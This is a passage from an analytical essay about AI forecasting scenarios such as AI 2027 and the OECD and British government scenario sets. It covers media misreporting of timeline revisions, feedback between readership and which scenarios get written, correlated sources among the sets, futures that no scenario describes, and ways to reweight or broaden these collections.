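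The team objected that this compared two different kinds of date. The old date, 2027, was the single most likely year, while the new dates were closer to medians, which for AGI usually fall later than the most likely year. The invented forecast used earlier peaks in 2027 and has a median of 2031, so a newspaper making the same comparison would report a four-year delay even if nobody had changed their mind.

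Kokotajlo's median for AGI had actually moved by between two and three years, from 2028 to December 2030, and his most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028. Anyone who compared the scenario's 2027 date for superintelligence with the new date of 2034 would have seen a seven-year delay. The coverage also attributed the dates on the team's new forecasting website to Kokotajlo, although the site's default settings were then Lifland's, and Lifland expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo did.

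Both Antena 3 and Večernji list did mention that 2027 had been only the most likely year, and quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the team's estimates had been later than 2027 from the start. But a reader would have had to get past the headline and work out what this meant for the comparison. Both outlets also said that AI kills everyone in the mid-2030s, whereas in *AI 2027* this happens in 2030. They probably copied that mistake from the same source.

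Kokotajlo and colleagues accept some responsibility, because they hadn't prominently displayed their old medians or their new most likely year. In November 2025 they had added a note to the scenario's front page that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, but this didn't prevent the error. After the articles appeared, they changed the website's default settings to Kokotajlo's. They also wrote to the publications, and the only one that replied denied that anything was wrong.

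Media mistakes like this one don't always make AGI look closer. By treating 2027 as a firm prediction, the articles made the original forecast look more extreme than it was, and then made the forecasters seem to retreat further than they had. People who read only the headlines could conclude that the forecasters had been badly wrong, and trust them less when they moved their dates earlier again later in 2026. Journalists could avoid most of this by asking for the same statistic, for the same person and milestone, on both dates.

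### What attention does to the next scenario

Kokotajlo has said that the popularity of an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, inspired the whole *AI 2027* project. Others have since copied the format, often with a year in the title. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, wrote *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a story about mass unemployment among office workers. Eight AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors wrote *Europe 2031*, in which Europe fails to build up its own AI, loses access to the leading systems and can't defend itself against AI-powered hackers.

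Both stories spread without the safety community's name attached. Pearl reports that the Citrini story caused stocks to dip, though he doesn't say by how much. Share prices fall for many reasons, so a careful study would compare the companies the story described as losers with similar companies it left out, in the hours after it began to circulate. Pearl also cites the Guardian's report that members of the European Parliament had read *Europe 2031* and that it had informed unofficial talks between Britain and Germany. If these reports are right, a dramatic scenario can reach investors and officials within months.

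Some people copy the format without the fast timeline. Within weeks of the launch, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported a first alternative scenario, which was slower than the original. In *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, a writer called Yitzi imagined that a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests would delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The team agreed that this could happen.

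The strength of the feedback depends on how many authors follow the audience. Suppose half of all scenarios are fast and a fast one gets twice as many readers as a slow one. If every author then chose a type in proportion to last year's readership, the fast share would rise to 67 per cent, then 80, then 89 over three years. But if only a fifth of authors did this and the rest stayed evenly split, the fast share would settle at about 54 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that differences in readership could make most scenarios fast or hardly change the mix. Interviews with authors about what they would have written if *AI 2027* had flopped would help show which is closer to the truth.

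Slow accounts benefit from the same feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor took the response to their essay as a strong signal to write more about the medium-term future. They renamed their newsletter after the essay, which they are expanding into a book for publication in 2027. They would probably not have done this if nobody had noticed the essay, so the journalists who covered it helped bring about more slow accounts.

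*AI 2040* is a less convincing counterexample, even though it has a later date in its title and the Washington Post covered it. Much of its publicity came from the earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. In July 2026 a Croatian report, tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, introduced it as a plan to save humanity by a writer already known for the sinister *AI 2027*. The same proposal from an unknown team would have better tested whether slower futures can attract attention without a frightening predecessor.

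The link from attention to money is harder to trace. Most of the AI Futures Project's recorded funding arrived after *AI 2027* came out, which fits the idea that publicity attracts donors, but donors may just have liked the work. Figures from 80,000 Hours show more directly how an audience could influence spending. Its *AI 2027* film cost 11 cents per hour watched, and the film about Grok cost 39 cents. A manager who looked only at these numbers would choose another subject like *AI 2027*.

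But 80,000 Hours doesn't know whether the films change what anyone does. It thinks an hour of viewing could be worth anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour reading its website, so the *AI 2027* film cost between 33 cents and $33 for the equivalent of one hour's reading. This uncertainty is far larger than the difference in cost between the two films, so the cheaper film may not have been the better use of money.

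Attention can also bring access to people in power, and both sides have had some. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, covered how soon AI would transform the economy and what policymakers should do. He and Kapoor have also spoken with many people in charge of AI strategy in various industries, and found that these people already thought along similar lines but had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype. The essay gave them arguments for what they were already doing. This kind of influence is less visible than alarming a vice president, but it may affect more decisions.

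Kokotajlo told the Washington Post, in remarks that tportal repeated, that an American president will one day panic about AI, and that he wants ideas like those in *AI 2040* to be part of public debate by then. If he is right about how leaders behave in a crisis, they will choose from the scenarios that they or their advisers already know. A slow scenario that few people have read would be little help at that point, however likely it was.

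## Whether the output of different communities balances out

Even if both communities' scenarios are biased, the biases might cancel. A minister who reads both *AI 2027* and an official scenario set would see an exaggeration in each direction, and together the two could give a fair picture if the exaggerations were equal in size.

The output of two communities balances out only under certain conditions. They have to produce comparable amounts, or the more prolific one will dominate the mixture. Their errors have to be independent, because averaging can't remove an error that both make. Readers have to see both kinds of scenario. Someone also has to write a scenario for every branch, because combining existing scenarios can't add a future that nobody has described.

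### Pooling two lopsided collections

In this invented example, one community writes mostly short-branch scenarios and the other mostly medium-branch ones. The benchmark is the invented one used earlier.

| Branch (invented figures) | First community | Second community | Pooled equally | Pooled with four times the attention on the first | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | 10% | 40% | 58% | 20% |
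| Medium | 20% | 50% | 35% | 26% | 30% |
| Long | 8% | 20% | 14% | 10% | 30% |
| Plateau | 2% | 20% | 11% | 6% | 20% |

Pooling the communities equally helps, because it lowers the short branch's share of scenarios from 70 per cent, in the first community alone, to 40 per cent. But that is still twice the branch's probability, and the long branch gets slightly less than half of its proper share. If the first community gets four times the attention, the short branch gets nearly three times its proper share and the long branch gets about a third of its own.

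A branch's pooled share always lies between the two communities' shares. Their leanings can therefore cancel on a branch only if one community writes too much about it and the other too little. That is true of the short branch, but both write too little about the long branch, so no weighting can bring it up to 30 per cent. Weights that correct one branch can also distort another. Giving the first community a sixth of the weight brings the short branch to exactly 20 per cent but raises the medium branch to 45 per cent, one and a half times its probability.

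Real official scenario sets do less to balance the total than the invented second community, which gives only 10 per cent of its scenarios to the short branch. AI matches or surpasses humans by 2030 in one of the OECD's four main scenarios (25 per cent). In the British set of 2026, the share is 20 or 60 per cent, depending on the definition of AGI. If the second community gave 25 per cent of its scenarios to the short branch, pooling the two communities equally would leave that branch with about 48 per cent of the total.

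The complaint about the safety community concerns dates, while the best-supported complaint about official scenarios is that the economy and institutions change too little in them. These errors concern different things, so they can't cancel out. Someone who reads *AI 2027* alongside the British Take-Off scenario will find early AGI in both, with less economic upheaval in the second.

Individual readers may also see an unbalanced mix of scenarios even when the field as a whole is balanced. If half the audience reads only the first community and the other half only the second, their combined reading matches the equal pool, but the first half sees the short branch in seven scenarios out of ten and the second half in one out of ten. The real audience is probably closer to this split than to one that reads everything, given how differently the best-known fast and slow accounts reached the public.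 Publishers could check by asking their subscribers which other scenarios they have read.

### How independent the scenario sets are

Pooling forecasts from different communities doesn't remove an error they share, even if their separate biases cancel exactly. Suppose one community's biases make its dates five years too early and the other's make them five years too late. Both also rely on the same measurement, which makes AGI look three years closer than it is. The first community's dates are then eight years too early and the second's are two years too late, so the average is three years too early, which is the full size of the shared error.

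The main scenario sets share both measurements and people. The Government Office for Science produced its 2026 set with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The set cites METR's figures on task length, eleven Epoch AI publications, the OECD set, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The OECD says its scenarios contributed "empirical foresight" to that assessment. Influence also ran the other way, because members of the assessment's writing team gave input to Hobbs and colleagues, who also interviewed Bengio.

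The Centre for Future Generations joined the AI Scenarios Network, an informal study group founded by Convergence Analysis. Researchers in the group met regularly to criticise each other's scenarios. The Centre also consulted 20 experts, including three from CIGI, the think tank that ran the Canadian exercise.

| Scenario set or study | Sources it shares with others | People and organisations it shares with others |
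|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | METR, Epoch AI, the OECD set, the *International AI Safety Report* | AI Security Institute, Hamish Hobbs |
| Hobbs and colleagues, for the OECD | METR, Epoch AI | The *International AI Safety Report*'s writers, Bengio, Jonas Sandbrink of the AI Security Institute |
| Centre for Future Generations | METR, Epoch AI, computing forecasts from *AI 2027* | Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027*, Hobbs and his co-author Dexter Docherty, staff of Epoch AI, RAND and CIGI |
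| Sarma and colleagues, for RAND | METR, Epoch AI, *AI 2027*, the *International AI Safety Report* | Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra, Arvind Narayanan |

Hobbs worked on both the OECD and British sets of scenarios and commented on the Centre's, so a take-off in all three amounts to fewer than three independent opinions. The Centre also used forecasts from *AI 2027* and Epoch AI as upper limits on the computing power that companies could use to train a model. It chose starting growth rates that ranged from 2.5-fold a year in its plateau scenario to 3.5-fold in its take-off scenario, and checked them against the 3.4-fold growth in *AI 2027*.

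Contact of this kind probably makes official and think-tank scenarios better informed, but it also makes them less able to balance the scenarios of people who expect AGI soon, because a set that those people help to shape is more likely to include a take-off. Advice can broaden a set in other ways, though. The Centre first assumed that an AI arms race between the United States and China would end in open conflict. Its reviewers suggested that the two countries might act more cautiously and settle into a long stand-off, so the team wrote both endings.

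The World Economic Forum drew on different people, mainly heads of strategy at large companies and its own foresight network, so its scenarios are probably more independent of the others. But corporate strategists tend to know less about AI research, so a more independent set can also be less expert.

### RAND's warning about correlated errors

Forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which Sarma and colleagues warn "can lead to correlated errors". The warning is part of their larger point that forecasts can change what they forecast. Their example is Moore's Law, which began as an observation about the steady improvement of computer chips. The industry then adopted it as a roadmap, and companies worked to keep pace with it because they expected to fall behind their rivals otherwise. Predictions of early AGI might similarly provoke regulation that delays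 it, or they might attract money and talent that bring it closer, in which case even a belief that spread through a network for poor reasons could come true.

In the same study, Sarma and colleagues treat a shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears in several "independent" methods: expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. These methods aren't fully independent, since anyone who forecasts on a prediction platform can look up the surveys and models first. But methods that share some errors still provide more evidence together than one does alone. Most of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey also hadn't thought much about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so they probably didn't copy their answers from a model.

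The RAND study raises the same issue because language models drafted most of its text. Between October and December 2025, the team used first OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and later Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The lead researcher supplied the outlines, and the team revised the drafts over dozens of exchanges. They found citations to papers that didn't exist and claims that went further than their sources, and each co-author checked every reference. They noticed no pattern in the models' errors that pushed the analysis in one direction, but remained alert to blind spots the models might share.

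Some such blind spots are likely, because companies train their models on much the same public writing. Sarma and colleagues also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and the makers of all three models are such organisations. But using a company's product is a much weaker tie than taking its money. The study also received feedback from people who disagree sharply about AI, including Kokotajlo, who expects AGI soon, and Narayanan, who expects slow change.

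Teams may also share sources simply because those sources are the best evidence available. Few organisations besides METR and Epoch AI collect data of this kind, and a team that ignored their data to stay independent would probably write worse scenarios. Using the same data also has not led everyone to the same conclusion. Hobbs and colleagues cite METR's trend and still describe outcomes ranging from a stall to superintelligence.

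A fault in one source can spread to many documents. Sarma and colleagues describe a controversy over FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for its development and could see most of the problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only when OpenAI announced its model's results. The OECD paper uses FrontierMath scores, which rose from 2 per cent in 2024 to 20 per cent in 2025, as evidence of progress. The controversy doesn't show that those scores were wrong, but readers of the scenarios would have had no easy way to tell if they were. Authors could measure this kind of dependence by redoing part of their analysis without one source. If the OECD's classes stayed roughly the same without METR's trend, their similarity to the British scenarios would be stronger evidence.

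### Futures that fall between the communities

Hardly anybody has written a detailed scenario in which AGI arrives after 2040. The OECD, British and World Economic Forum scenarios all stop at 2030, and the Centre for Future Generations' projections run to about 2032. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives late only because governments agree to slow it down. But by the rough arithmetic used earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts about 80 per cent of its probability on AGI arriving after 2039 or never. Even in the latest survey of AI researchers, about half of the probability falls after 2042.

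Scenarios that stop at 2030 leave out a disagreement among the experts the OECD interviewed. Some expected fairly slow progress until 2030, but thought that in later decades AI would reach the abilities it has in the OECD's fastest scenario. Others doubted that AI would match humans even over decades. Whether a government should be preparing for AGI depends on which group it believes. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios aren't exhaustive and mention another possibility, rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau.

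The British set does look further ahead, but briefly. In three short paragraphs, the outlook to 2040 for Slow Burn suggests that a new kind of AI system could end the slowdown, and that institutions might either have had more time to prepare or be caught off guard. It adds that China might have overtaken the United States by then. These developments would make a good plot for a long-branch scenario.

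Sarma and colleagues give one row of a table to people who expect AGI in the 2050s or later, with policies that focus on governing narrow AI systems and avoid preparing too much. They consider lasting stagnation plausible and list possible causes, such as tighter credit, a public backlash and a shortage of computing power, but they don't develop a scenario for it. They say this would require a different literature, on how earlier technologies spread and how hype turns into disappointment. Someone who has spent years on AGI forecasts would have to learn another subject to write such a scenario.

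People who study AI mostly write about the next few years, and people who plan for the 2040s mostly assume ordinary technical progress, so this gap can appear even if nobody is biased.

There are also almost no scenarios in which society is slow to adopt very capable AI, even though Sarma and colleagues count this among the main positions in the debate. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that people will use AI more as it becomes more capable. It acknowledges that laws, habits or limited access could keep use low, but its only scenario with superhuman AI also has unprecedentedly fast adoption. In *AI 2027*, powerful AI transforms the economy within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor would be the obvious people to write a slow-adoption scenario, but they object to detailed scenarios on principle.

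Scenario writers leave out some futures because they seem less useful. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, says it chose the five scenarios in *The future of AI* to provoke thought as well as for their plausibility. It started from nine yes-or-no factors, which make 512 combinations. In one type of scenario it dropped, anyone could download powerful AI models and there was no large-scale misuse. It left this out "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the team wanted a manageable number of scenarios. That choice is reasonable for a single set, but if most teams make it, readers will rarely see the benign version and may assume that experts have ruled it out.

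### What climate researchers do with their collections

Climate researchers have many more scenarios and longer experience of combining them. Teams around the world run integrated assessment models, which link the economy, the energy system and the climate, and they contribute the results to shared databases. Researchers call these collections "ensembles of opportunity", meaning that they contain whatever the teams had a reason to run and were not designed to cover the possibilities evenly. The proportion of scenarios that keep warming below 2°C is therefore weak evidence of how likely that outcome is.

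*AI 2027* and its imitators form a similar unplanned collection, and readers face the same choice about how to treat it. According to *Quantifying Decarbonization Speed Across Climate Scenarios* (2026), existing studies mostly use a subset of scenarios of interest or treat all scenarios equally. Both approaches assign weights to the scenarios, whether or not researchers intend it. The paper's own method reduces each scenario to a single measure and examines the distribution of that measure across the collection. The result summarises how ambitious the published scenarios are, without extra assumptions about which ones are likely.

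An AI version could record when AGI arrives in each published scenario, under a stated definition, and plot the dates. Nobody appears to have measured the over-representation ratio properly, and this would provide the published shares needed to calculate it, but not the benchmark.

Analysts can also correct a collection by reweighting it. They often begin by removing scenarios that fail basic checks, such as those whose recent emissions don't match the historical record. They can then give less weight to near-copies. If six of ten AI scenarios closely follow *AI 2027* and the other four are all different, the *AI 2027* type makes up 60 per cent of the collection. Giving each of the six a weight of one sixth makes them count together as one scenario out of five, or 20 per cent. With a benchmark, analysts can also weight each branch by its benchmark probability divided by its share of the collection.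 In the equal pool above, each short-branch scenario would then count half as much as before and each long-branch one about 2.1 times as much.

All of these corrections are harder for AI. Checking scenarios against events would count against *AI 2027*, which made many dated predictions and got some wrong, but not against a scenario too vague to check. Deciding what counts as a copy takes judgement, because two teams can arrive at the same story separately. AI scenarios also use different units, whereas climate scenarios all report emissions. The OECD scores nine abilities from 1 to 5, the British set scores six uncertainties on a separate 1-to-5 scale, and the Centre for Future Generations projects the size of training runs and results on a METR test of AI research tasks.

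Reweighting also can't correct for a branch that no scenario describes, and it is unreliable when few do. If only one scenario in 100 described the long branch, it would have to count 30 times to match the benchmark, and any mistake in it would distort the reader's whole view of that branch.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is for authors to disclose their own forecasts. Beside each scenario they could print their median date for AGI, their most likely date, and the probability they give to that scenario. This would take minutes, and *AI 2027* is some evidence that it helps careful readers, who could use the published dates to check whether its authors were sincere. Newspapers still confused the most likely year with the median. Officials may not want to put their names to a date, but a department could publish the range of its team's answers anonymously.

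Stating how likely each scenario is would take little extra work, since most teams already consult experts. The Centre for Future Generations considered this and decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to appreciate each possibility and not dwell on which was more probable. Hobbs and colleagues thought the uncertainty was too great, which is a good reason not to give a single precise number but a weaker reason to give no numbers. Hobbs and colleagues did ask their experts what level of AI performance to expect in 2030, and the answers matched the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues. Readers who see only the four summaries can't know this. Each expert could divide 100 points among the four scenarios by likelihood, and the OECD could publish the spread of answers.

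We don't know whether such figures would improve anyone's plans. Officials might ignore every scenario below 20 per cent, which would defeat the purpose of a varied set. Sarma and colleagues point out that decision-makers learn little from a probability alone about what their choices would change, and prefer forecasts that depend on which policy a government adopts. A foresight unit could run the same workshop with and without probabilities and compare the resulting plans.

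Mixed teams of authors would need more resources, mainly time. Sarma and colleagues suggest bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, and think that well-organised disagreement is more valuable than consensus. The Centre for Future Generations found even consultation difficult, as some important experts were too busy at first and others agreed to help but couldn't participate fully. Its experts mostly commented on drafts, after the team had chosen an initial list of futures. A mixed team could choose different futures from the start, but it might compromise on a scenario that none of its members believes. To avoid this, each side could write the branch it finds most likely and let the other side criticise it.

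Software could partly take over the choice of which futures to describe. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) note in *Polyscene* that workshops usually produce three to five scenarios, and that evidence is mixed on whether scenario planning reduces participants' biases. In their system, an analyst describes the starting situation and the events that could follow. The program finds every distinct outcome that a limited number of events can produce, without ranking them by likelihood.

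Abdelwahed and colleagues tried the program on relations between six countries as of January 2021. The countries form 15 pairs, each either at war or not, which gives 32,768 combinations. With a limit of five events, the program found eight outcomes. Five pairs went to war in at least one outcome, including all three pairs that did so by January 2026. In a trial on shipping, the program found the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal but missed later stoppages at factories. Because the researchers built the models after these events, the trials are weak evidence that the program would have found them in advance. Neither trial was about AI. For AI timelines, the program would produce a long stagnation only if the analyst had included events that could cause one. It might be most useful for checking which outcomes a team has left out.

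Only commissioning new scenarios can fill the missing branches, but matching the benchmark just by adding scenarios would be wasteful. If the equal pool contained 100 scenarios, 40 would be in the short branch. Making those 40 a fifth of the total would take 100 new scenarios, with 25 in the medium branch, 46 in the long branch and 29 in the plateau. At $30,000 each, they would cost $3 million. Many would resemble each other, and few would be read.

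Two or three thorough scenarios would be a better use of the money, such as one in which AGI arrives in the 2040s and one in which society is slow to adopt superhuman AI. The *AI 2027* prize drew disappointing entries, so a funder should pay authors in advance and look for ones who find the scenario likely. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 may write a 2045 scenario as if nothing had happened in the intervening 16 years, whereas an author who expects AGI in 2045 has to explain what happens during that time.
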